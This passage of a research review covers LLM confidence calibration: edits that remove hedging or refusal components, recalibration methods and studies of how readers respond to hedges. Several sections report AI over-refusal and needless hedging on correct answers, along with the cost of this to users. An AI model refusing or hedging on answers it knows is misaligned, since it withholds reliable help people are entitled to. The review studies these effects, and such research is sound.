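| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Judged by ECE, mean ablation almost perfected the model's calibration. But a constant forecast, like that of the base-rate forecaster described earlier, can do the same. With confidence c on every answer and accuracy a, its scores are

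ECE = |c − a|

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The ablated model has an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. If Llama gets about a fifth of the PopQA questions right, stating the same confidence for every question would score about as well, so the ablated model's stated confidence would be no more useful than that. If Llama gets a quarter right, a constant forecast would score 0.188, and the ablated model would retain some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

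Two details suggest the constant forecast. First, mean ablation removes any information the ten components carried about the particular answer. Second, the three strongest steering settings have almost the same Brier score as mean ablation, which would happen if all four interventions pushed the stated confidence to a similar low value on nearly every question. Steering at 0.5 has a higher ECE but a lower Brier score than mean ablation, so it must separate right answers from wrong ones better.

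Mean ablation was also unreliable. For Llama on MMLU, it lowered ECE only from 0.171 to 0.166 and slightly worsened the Brier score. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced ECE on NQOpen from 0.626 to 0.615, while steering at 0.6 reduced it to 0.109. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether even the best settings distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than the unedited model does. Methods that only remap the stated numbers, such as Platt scaling, reached a similarly low ECE in several of these tests.

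A developer who wants firmer answers would not remove this circuit, because it raises confidence. But any edit meant to make answers firmer needs the same check for whether the model's forecasts are nearly the same for every question.

### Twenty features behind "might"

Removing parts that produce uncertain wording has the opposite effect. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in Qwen3-4B with short logic puzzles, 300 that leave the answer open and 150 that settle it. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is.

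The model could express uncertainty in three ways: in words, by replying "I don't know", or with a score from 1 to 5. It was always certain when the puzzle determined the answer. When the puzzle left the answer open, it was wrongly certain 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score.

The researchers used transcoders to find the parts responsible. A transcoder approximates an MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. From layers 20 to 29, the researchers selected the 20 features that best combined two properties: they were more active in open puzzles than in settled ones, and they pushed the output towards "might" or "could".

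They then suppressed these 20 features on the 206 open puzzles that the model had answered with proper uncertainty. As they cut the features' activations to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of normal, the share of correctly uncertain replies fell to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%. With the features fully off, the model answered every puzzle assertively. Suppressing random features had almost no effect.

When the researchers suppressed the 20 features most specific to settled puzzles in the same way, the model still answered all 150 correctly and assertively. They conclude that assertive wording is the default, which many shared features support, while uncertain wording depends on a small group of features that override that default. A small edit can therefore remove a model's hedging completely, but an equally small edit may not remove its assertiveness.

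Removing the components could only do harm here. The evidence in each of the 206 puzzles left the answer open, so every assertive reply claimed more than the evidence supported. Removal also could not help on the puzzles where the evidence did settle the answer, because the model already answered those without hedging.

Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the same features on puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain. When the model stated its confidence in words, 32 of 34 errors became uncertain replies. When it had the option of saying "I don't know", 30 of 82 did. On the numeric scale, only one of 241 did, because the model gave the top score an average probability of 95% on these errors and the boost was too weak to displace it. Features that control wording can therefore have almost no effect on numeric confidence. The three tests amplified the features only where the model had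 erred, so they don't measure how many needless hedges a general boost would add.

The features also worked in other languages. Boosting them where the model had erred raised accuracy on the open puzzles from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese, so they don't just promote particular English words. But the experiment used one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the model's uncertainty came from missing evidence in a puzzle. Uncertainty about a fact the model recalls poorly may depend on other features.

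### Steering how sure an answer sounds

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected factual questions that a model answered hesitantly and others that it answered firmly. They averaged the model's activations at the end of the questions in each group, and the difference between the two averages gave one direction per layer. Adding this direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain, in three models and on three sets of questions.

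The researchers compared this verbal uncertainty with semantic uncertainty, which they measured by sampling several answers and computing the entropy over their meanings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. How uncertain the model sounded was therefore often a poor guide to whether it would give the same answer again.

Ji and colleagues tried to bring semantic and verbal uncertainty closer together by adding the direction only where they detected a probable error. The more semantic uncertainty exceeded verbal uncertainty, the more strongly they added it. The table shows averages over the three datasets before and after steering.

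| Model | Confident wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

In Mistral-7B, confident wrong answers fell by 17.8 percentage points, and right answers fell by 1.9 points. Wrong answers overall fell by 11.5 points, mainly because the model refused more often. The other 6.3 points of the 17.8-point drop were answers that were still wrong but now hedged.

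Disturbing the model in random directions produced part of the gain. On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the 19.0% achieved with the uncertainty direction. On NQ-Open, the uncertainty direction did much better, reducing confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors.

A developer who wanted firmer answers would subtract the direction. Ji and colleagues plotted how certain the answers sounded after subtraction, but not how many were right. Their results for adding the direction suggest how subtracting it would affect accuracy. If adding it mostly turns confident errors into refusals and hedged errors, subtracting it should mostly turn refusals and hedged errors into confident errors, and recover few right answers. The effects may not be exact opposites, because Ji and colleagues added the direction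 selectively, while a permanent edit would apply to every question.

### Refusing to answer about unfamiliar names

Some models decline to answer when they don't recognize the person or thing in a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large set, to find the directions involved. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

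Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The strongest unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. The refusals learned in post-training therefore seem to rely partly on features that the base model already had for telling known names from unknown ones.

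The researchers tested this on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of name. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unedited model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when this feature was strengthened.

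They also removed the unknown-name direction permanently. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, they changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W_new = W − W dᵀd

so that no component could write along d any more. Refusals about unknown names fell sharply. Of the interventions on refusals, this is the closest to what a developer would do to get a model that hesitates less. The model had got every tested fact about these names wrong, so an answer in place of a refusal would most likely be false. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

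One finding is consistent with the view that such components keep a model from using facts it has stored. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later heads, which normally retrieve facts about a name, attend less to the name, even for known names. If the feature is mistakenly active on a known name, it could block an answer the model would otherwise recall, and removing the feature might restore that answer. Measuring how often this happens would require counting right and wrong answers separately after the removal, including for known names that the model had declined to answer questions about.

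Overriding these features affects what the model claims to know, as well as whether it answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature slightly increased this tendency. Strengthening the unknown-name feature on known names made "yes" less likely.

### Which removals reach the model's reports

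How directly an edit damages honest reporting depends largely on which layers it changes. The features for "might" and for unknown names are in the middle layers and help produce the uncertain reply itself. Experiments on both show causally that removing them takes away correct warnings. Removing entropy neurons from the last layer should affect only the choice of tokens and leave the model's assessment of a given answer intact. The same should hold for Lv and colleagues' edit to GPT-2 small, because both the attention they masked and the vector they subtracted are in the last layer.

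A last-layer edit could make a model abstain less often without changing any of the features that detect an unfamiliar name. If the edit favours "Canberra" over "I" at the start of a reply, the model may give an answer where it would otherwise have begun "I don't know". After that first token, it has mostly lost the chance to refuse, although it can still add a doubt or admit one when asked.

None of these studies removed entropy neurons, copy-suppressing heads or final-layer suppression from an assistant and then asked how sure it was. A test could first give the edited and unedited models the same answers and compare the confidence they state. If the edit affects only the last layer and is switched off before the model replies, the two distributions of stated confidence must be identical, so this comparison also checks that the edit works as intended. Leaving the edit on during the reply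 would show how much it changes the model's choice of numbers and hedging words. Each model would then answer questions freely, including some with invented names, and the researchers would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

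## Tests of recalibration as a repair or an alternative

A developer could remove a dampening component and then correct the resulting overconfidence by recalibration. Recalibration uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a rule that converts each confidence into a better one. The rule can raise or lower confidences, but it gives the same result for any two answers that had the same confidence in the edited model. Whether recalibration can repair an edit therefore depends on which differences in confidence the edit preserves.

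### Three ways to remap confidence

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T. Decoding temperature does the same, but a developer can apply temperature scaling to the reported confidence alone and leave the choice of tokens unchanged. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled questions.

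Platt scaling starts from a single confidence c and fits two numbers, a and b:

new confidence = σ(a · ln(c/(1 − c)) + b)

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The number a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and b shifts them all up or down. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0. The shift matters when a model gives high confidence to answers that are mostly wrong. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 to the probabilities Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its own answers being true on a set of hard mathematics problems. With these values, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.38. Temperature scaling can't lower a yes-or-no score of 0.90 below 0.50.

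Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It sorts the labelled answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the more confident one has the lower accuracy. Suppose equal numbers of answers with confidence 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are right 55%, 50% and 65% of the time. The method merges the first two groups and maps both to 52.5%, and it maps 0.8 to 65%. It can fit any rising curve, but merging groups removes some distinctions between answers.

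The table shows how much these methods helped Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. Confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

| Problems | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |

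About 50 labelled examples were enough for most of the improvement. Hard problems needed fewer than easy ones because a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident errors to learn from. Other researchers have used far more data, such as Zhou and colleagues, who fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression on 12,000 to 15,000 examples.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, note that a strictly increasing map, which can't change AUROC, also can't change the error rate among the most confident half of the answers, or any other share. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) says that recalibration methods of this kind require higher confidence to already go with higher accuracy.

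### When the repair works

An edit is easiest to repair when it multiplies every logit by the same constant. If removing a component doubles all logits on every question, a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities exactly, and the edit has then achieved nothing. A single temperature also largely repaired the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, so damage close to this kind does occur.

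The repair has to divide all the logits, because remapping only the top probability may not be enough. Suppose a model gives the two options for one question probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the four options for another 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%. Doubling the logits raises the top probabilities to 69% and 82%, so the model becomes more confident in its second answer than in its first. Dividing the doubled logits by a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities, while any increasing function of the top probability would keep the second answer ahead.

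Known dampening components don't act uniformly. Entropy neurons scale the logits by an amount that varies with the text, and copy-suppressing heads act mainly on tokens that the model is about to repeat. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 familiar questions and 55 of 100 questions where its knowledge is shaky, and a component lowers its confidence mostly on the shaky ones. With the component, the model's confidence is 0.95 on the familiar questions and 0.55 on the shaky ones. Without it, the model gives the same answers, but its confidence is 0.95 on all of them.

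| | Familiar | Shaky | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.1475 |
| Edited model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
| Edited model, recalibrated | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |

Overall accuracy is 75%, so recalibration lowers every confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and brings the ECE to zero. It recovers only half of the loss in Brier score, because the edited model gives both kinds of question the same confidence and recalibration can't separate them. A user who needs 80% certainty could accept the intact model's 100 answers to familiar questions and get five errors. With the edited model, the same user would accept all 200 answers and get 50 errors. After recalibration, no answer reaches 80%, so the user has to discard all 200, including 95 correct answers to familiar questions.

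Recalibration works better if the edit narrows the gap in confidence between familiar and shaky questions without erasing it. If the edited model reported 0.97 on familiar questions and 0.90 on shaky ones, Platt scaling with a at about 2.15 and b at about −4.5 would restore 0.95 and 0.55. Temperature scaling could not, because it cannot move one value a little and the other a lot. In practice, confidence varies within each group, so the groups' ranges overlap once the gap is small, and no remapping can separate answers whose order has reversed.

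Using information besides the confidence score can help recalibration. *Fine-grained Approaches* uses local Platt scaling, which clusters similar cases and fits a separate map for each cluster. In the example, separate maps for familiar and shaky questions would restore the original confidences, as long as we could sort the questions by something other than the model's confidence.

### Switching off heads that support confident errors

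Unlike remapping, a selective edit can change which answers get high confidence. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) look for attention heads that contribute to confident errors and switch them off. Their method, CoCHI, is nearly the opposite of removing a dampening component, since it targets heads that raise confidence where it should be low.

CoCHI starts from at most 40 labelled multiple-choice questions and sorts them into four groups by whether the model's answer is right and whether its confidence is above or below 50%. It gives each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, and trains the gates to reproduce the model's own predictions in each group. One round of training pushes the gates towards closing and another towards staying open. A head whose gate stays open in both rounds supports the behaviour of that group. The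 candidates for removal are the heads that support confident errors and those that don't support confident right answers. CoCHI ranks these heads by gate size and switches off the top few on every question. The main text recommends switching off six to eight heads, but the appendix gives ten for LLaMA-3.1-8B and eight for the two other models.

The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
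|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.601 ± 0.006 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.521 ± 0.014 | 0.194 ± 0.007 |
| CoCHI | 0.612 ± 0.063 | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.517 ± 0.024 | 0.174 ± 0.001 |
| Random heads off | 0.211 ± 0.008 | 0.433 ± 0.274 | | |

CoCHI's advantage in ECE is 0.008, smaller than its own spread of 0.009. The paper does not give the number of test questions, though most of its accuracies would fit averages over three runs of 500. With 500 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance, so both methods may be near the limit of what the test can detect. The improvement is larger than the spread for Brier score but not for log loss. CoCHI maintained accuracy on average, but its accuracy varied about ten times as much as with temperature scaling, which never changes an answer.

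In other tests, CoCHI again had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all three models on MMLU, medical exam questions and school science questions. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, although Ren and colleagues also chose the number of heads by searching for the lowest ECE.

The comparison with random heads is hard to interpret because the paper calls the random mask "size-matched" without specifying which mask it matches. If the random mask covered ten heads, about 1% of the model's 1,024, a fall below the 25% guessing rate would be surprising. Broader versions of CoCHI, which skip the final selection, also score between 0.20 and 0.24, so the random mask may have been as large as theirs. In that case, the result shows that switching off many heads ruins the model, but it reveals little about whether CoCHI picked the right ten.

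### Acting only when an error is likely

CoCHI switches off the same heads on every question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, make the edit depend on the question, with a method they call Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention. The model solves a mathematics problem, writes its answer, and then fills in a field with "yes" or "no" for whether it is confident. A probe trained on labelled answers reads the activations just before that field and estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method changes the output of later attention heads:

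new output = (1 + (g − 1)p) × old output

Each head has its own trained number g. When a head has g = 0 and the probe estimate is 0.8, the head's output falls to 20% of its normal size. At an estimate of 0.3, the output stays the same. Training rewards changing "yes" to "no" after wrong answers and penalizes that change after right ones. Accuracy stays the same because the answer is already complete.

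Li and colleagues studied two small models, using 5,000 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. They intervened either at the last token before the "yes" or "no", or at the five tokens before that one.

| Model and intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers: "yes" turned to "no" | Right answers: "yes" turned to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 21.9% | 66.5% | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 11.7% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
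| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 9.2% | 91.1% | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, none | 26.3% | 76.8% | | |
| Gemma3-4B, last token | 16.9% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens | 23.6% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The abstract pairs the 82.2% of errors corrected with the 5.1% of right answers damaged, but these figures come from different settings. If 77 of 100 confident answers were right, intervening at the last token would withdraw confidence from about 19 of the 23 wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. The other setting would withdraw it from about 15 wrong answers and 4 right ones.

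The rise in AUROC for Qwen3-4B matters most for the question of repair, because remapping could not have produced it. The activations contained information about errors that the model's "yes" or "no" did not reflect. With 5,000 test problems, sampling error can't explain so large a change, but Li and colleagues report only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The effect on Gemma3-4B was much weaker, and the probes were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in that model. Li and colleagues compare their method with ordinary steering, which changed almost nothing. They do not compare it with reporting the probe's estimate directly as the confidence, which would use the same information without changing any heads.

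A developer who wants firmer answers could reverse the design and switch off a dampening component only where a probe predicts that the answer is right. In the earlier example, this would keep confidence low on shaky questions. Li and colleagues did not test this version, and its success would depend on the probe's accuracy.

### Using the base model's probabilities

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, so some researchers use a base model's probabilities to correct the assistant trained from it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, feed the assistant's finished answer into the base model and take the average probability of its tokens there as the confidence. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on trivia, on questions people typed into a search engine (Natural Questions) and on MMLU:

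| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | Natural Questions: ECE | Brier | MMLU: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| The same, after temperature scaling with labels | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.046 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Base model's probabilities | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

On trivia, the base model did about as well as temperature scaling without needing any labels. On Natural Questions, it halved the error, but the remaining error was still large. On MMLU, the two methods had similar ECEs, but the base model's Brier score was much lower. Its confidence must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones better, which means it provided information that rescaling the assistant's confidence could not recover.

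Running a second model roughly doubles the compute needed to score an answer, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the assistant's last-layer activations to those of the base model. The map gave an average ECE of 0.186 over five datasets and three assistants, compared with 0.164 for running the base model itself. They conclude that post-training had not entirely destroyed the information needed for calibration.

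Luo, Wang and colleagues' method, DACA, uses the base model only to choose a temperature for the assistant. Matching the assistant's confidence to the base model's on every question makes the assistant underconfident. When the two models choose different answers, the base model gives the assistant's answer a low probability, even though the assistant is usually more accurate. DACA therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU, it cut ECE from 23.68% to 8.60%, slightly below the 9.75% that temperature scaling reached with labels.

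Discarding every question on which the models disagree wastes data. In one medical test, they disagreed on a median of 29% of questions. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps these questions but weights each one by how much the base model and other pretrained models support the assistant's choice. Its average ECE across 12 assistants on that test was 5.07 percentage points, compared with 6.65 for DACA.

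They also work out when a best temperature exists. If the average of the assistant's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is above their plain average, some finite temperature fits best. Otherwise, the fit keeps improving as the temperature rises, and the assistant ends up treating all options as equally likely. For example, logits of 4, 1, 1 and 0 have a plain average of 1.5. If the base model gives the options 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the weighted average is 1.2, so fitting this question alone would raise the temperature without limit. SupportCal applies the test to the weighted average over all questions, so a few such cases don't cause a problem.

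The same approach could repair an edited model, with the unedited one as the reference. If the removed component is in the last layer, this would take little extra compute, because both versions share all the earlier computation. The system could compute the last step twice, taking its answer from the version without the component and its confidence from the version with it, so the component would still be in use.

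### Whether the repair survives a change of subject

A map fitted on one subject may be wrong for another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with models acting as judges, which state a probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted each map in one of eight areas, such as mathematics, code or summaries, and applied it in another. The table shows the main set of 448 transfers, using eight open models. Negative changes are improvements.

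| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, from one other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from one other area | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, from all other areas together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, from 16 answers in the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

The most flexible methods transferred worst, and 16 labels from the new area helped more than any recalibration map fitted in another area. Transferred maps could do more harm to models that were already better calibrated. With four stronger judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt maps from another area made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer. Because the full study's 1,176 transfers reuse the same few models and areas,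 Afrin and Shihab widen their error margins.

They also prove that unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration in a new area. Suppose the questions and the model's scores look identical in two areas, but 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Any method without labels must report the same confidence in both, so it will be off by at least 25 points in one of them. Methods that rely on a base model avoid this error only if the base model happens to be calibrated in the new area, and on Natural Questions it was not.

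Difficulty matters as well as subject. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that an isotonic map fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K lowered ECE on the harder GSMHard by 0.209, but a map fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. The second map probably lowered high confidence scores too far for the easier problems, where confident answers are mostly right. Moving a map between models could do more damage. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458. A map fitted before a model is edited may therefore not suit the edited model, so a developer should refit it after the edit.

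*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset, and proposes learning the temperature during training instead. When Tan and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a different dataset, its ECE rose by 0.089 on average, while the calibration of their linear map to the base model did not get worse. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), however, Platt maps fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on the other two, most reliably when the confidence came from agreement between several sampled answers.

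A component inside the network has an advantage over a fixed recalibration map because its effect can vary with the input. But it can also fail on unfamiliar text, as the late layers did when Singh and colleagues rewrote news stories in a misleading style. A fair test would compare the intact model with the edited and recalibrated one on subjects not used to fit the map.

### Measurements for judging an edit

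A test should fit a new temperature or Platt map to both the edited and intact models, using the same labelled questions, before comparing them. Otherwise, it can attribute to the edit an improvement that recalibration alone would have produced. Afrin and Shihab prefer Brier score and log loss to ECE because a constant forecast can have a low ECE. The table adds measurements for the other ways an edit can produce misleading results.

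| Measurement | Result that would favour the edit |
|---|---|
| Answers corrected and answers spoiled at temperature 0, counted separately | Clearly more corrected than spoiled, including on questions the intact model gets wrong |
| Brier score and log loss over all questions, after recalibrating both models | Lower than for the intact model |
| ECE, before and after recalibration | No higher than for the intact model |
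| AUROC | No lower than for the intact model |
| Coverage and error rate at the certainty users need, such as 80% | More questions answered at the same error rate |
| The intact model at a lower decoding temperature, or with an example in the prompt | The edit does better than both |
| Removal of random components of the same kind and number | A clearly different effect |
| Stated confidence and refusals, including questions about invented names | No rise in confident false answers |
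| New subjects, and prompts with accurate, misleading or no documents | The gains persist without refitting the map |

Recalibration needs to be checked at a fixed threshold even when it improves average scores. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 50% and otherwise abstains, with each abstention penalized half as much as an error. Platt maps fitted on other areas raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because they pushed many scores below the threshold and halved the share of answers accepted.

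The test set also has to be large enough to detect the effect. If an edit changes 20 answers out of 1,000, correcting 12 and spoiling 8, accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points. But an edit that was equally likely to correct or spoil each answer it changed would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

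## Studies of people who rely on the answers

The value of a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" depends on what readers do with it. Researchers have tested this by showing people similar answers worded with different degrees of certainty. They changed the wording, not the network, so their results apply to an edit to the model only to the extent that it changes what people read. Suppressing the features behind "might" changes the text, but rescaling the final logits at temperature 0 does not.

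### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

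In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability.

| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | AUROC |
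|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right. Wording that matched the models' confidence gave readers some of that information. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

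The choice of questions may account for part of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% to 63%. The benefit of matched wording is also somewhat inflated, because they chose the cut-offs between the three phrases that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above 0.589.

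For GPT-3.5, the best rule was to say "I am sure" when the model's probability was above 0.75. If an assistant chose its wording this way, an edit that pushed nearly all its probabilities above 0.75 would make it say "I am sure" nearly every time, and readers would lose the information they had been getting from the wording.

Matched wording improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge helps people choose better answers only if they have a better source to turn to, such as a search engine or an expert.

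### Readers treat plain statements as certain

In the experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people read questions about obscure capitals, such as Palau's, and decided whether to rely on a fictional assistant or look up the answer later. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. They relied on the assistant about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or used a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it hedged. Removing a hedge therefore has much the same effect on readers as adding "I'm certain".

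In further experiments, new groups of 25 people got 50 questions each, with feedback after every decision. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right decision 97% of the time. Two other groups saw five misleading replies among the first 20 questions, and accurate wording after that.

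| Misleading replies | Right decisions, first 20 questions | Right decisions, last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more damage at first than false certainty did, but people recovered from them completely. After false certainty, people kept making more mistakes, and they also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the first experiment did (9% against 3%). The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised all the scores.

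### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw no hedges, and the other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

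First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase was not statistically significant. People without the assistant were the most accurate, at 74.2%, because nearly all of them searched the web, while most of the others did not.

Random hedges could help because the assistant was wrong half the time, which made any added caution useful. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how accurate an assistant could be before random hedges did more harm than good.

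| Wording | Participants' accuracy when the assistant was right, unhedged → hedged | When it was wrong, unhedged → hedged | Break-even accuracy of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% | 74% |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% | 57% |

With first-person hedges, for example, participants gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones, so the gains and losses cancel if the assistant is right 74% of the time. The break-even points are rough because each rests on only eight questions. They also depend on the comparison group, since on questions the assistant got right, the groups with hedges did no worse than the group that saw no hedges at all. Still, results from an unreliable assistant may not apply to a good one, because poorly placed hedges do more harm when the assistant is right more often.

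### Hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether hedges still help when they depend on the model's own uncertainty. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose correctly only 36% of the time in these recordings. The researchers asked 210 people, about 42 per group, whether they would accept each move. The groups discussed below could not see the board.

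| Message from the model | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

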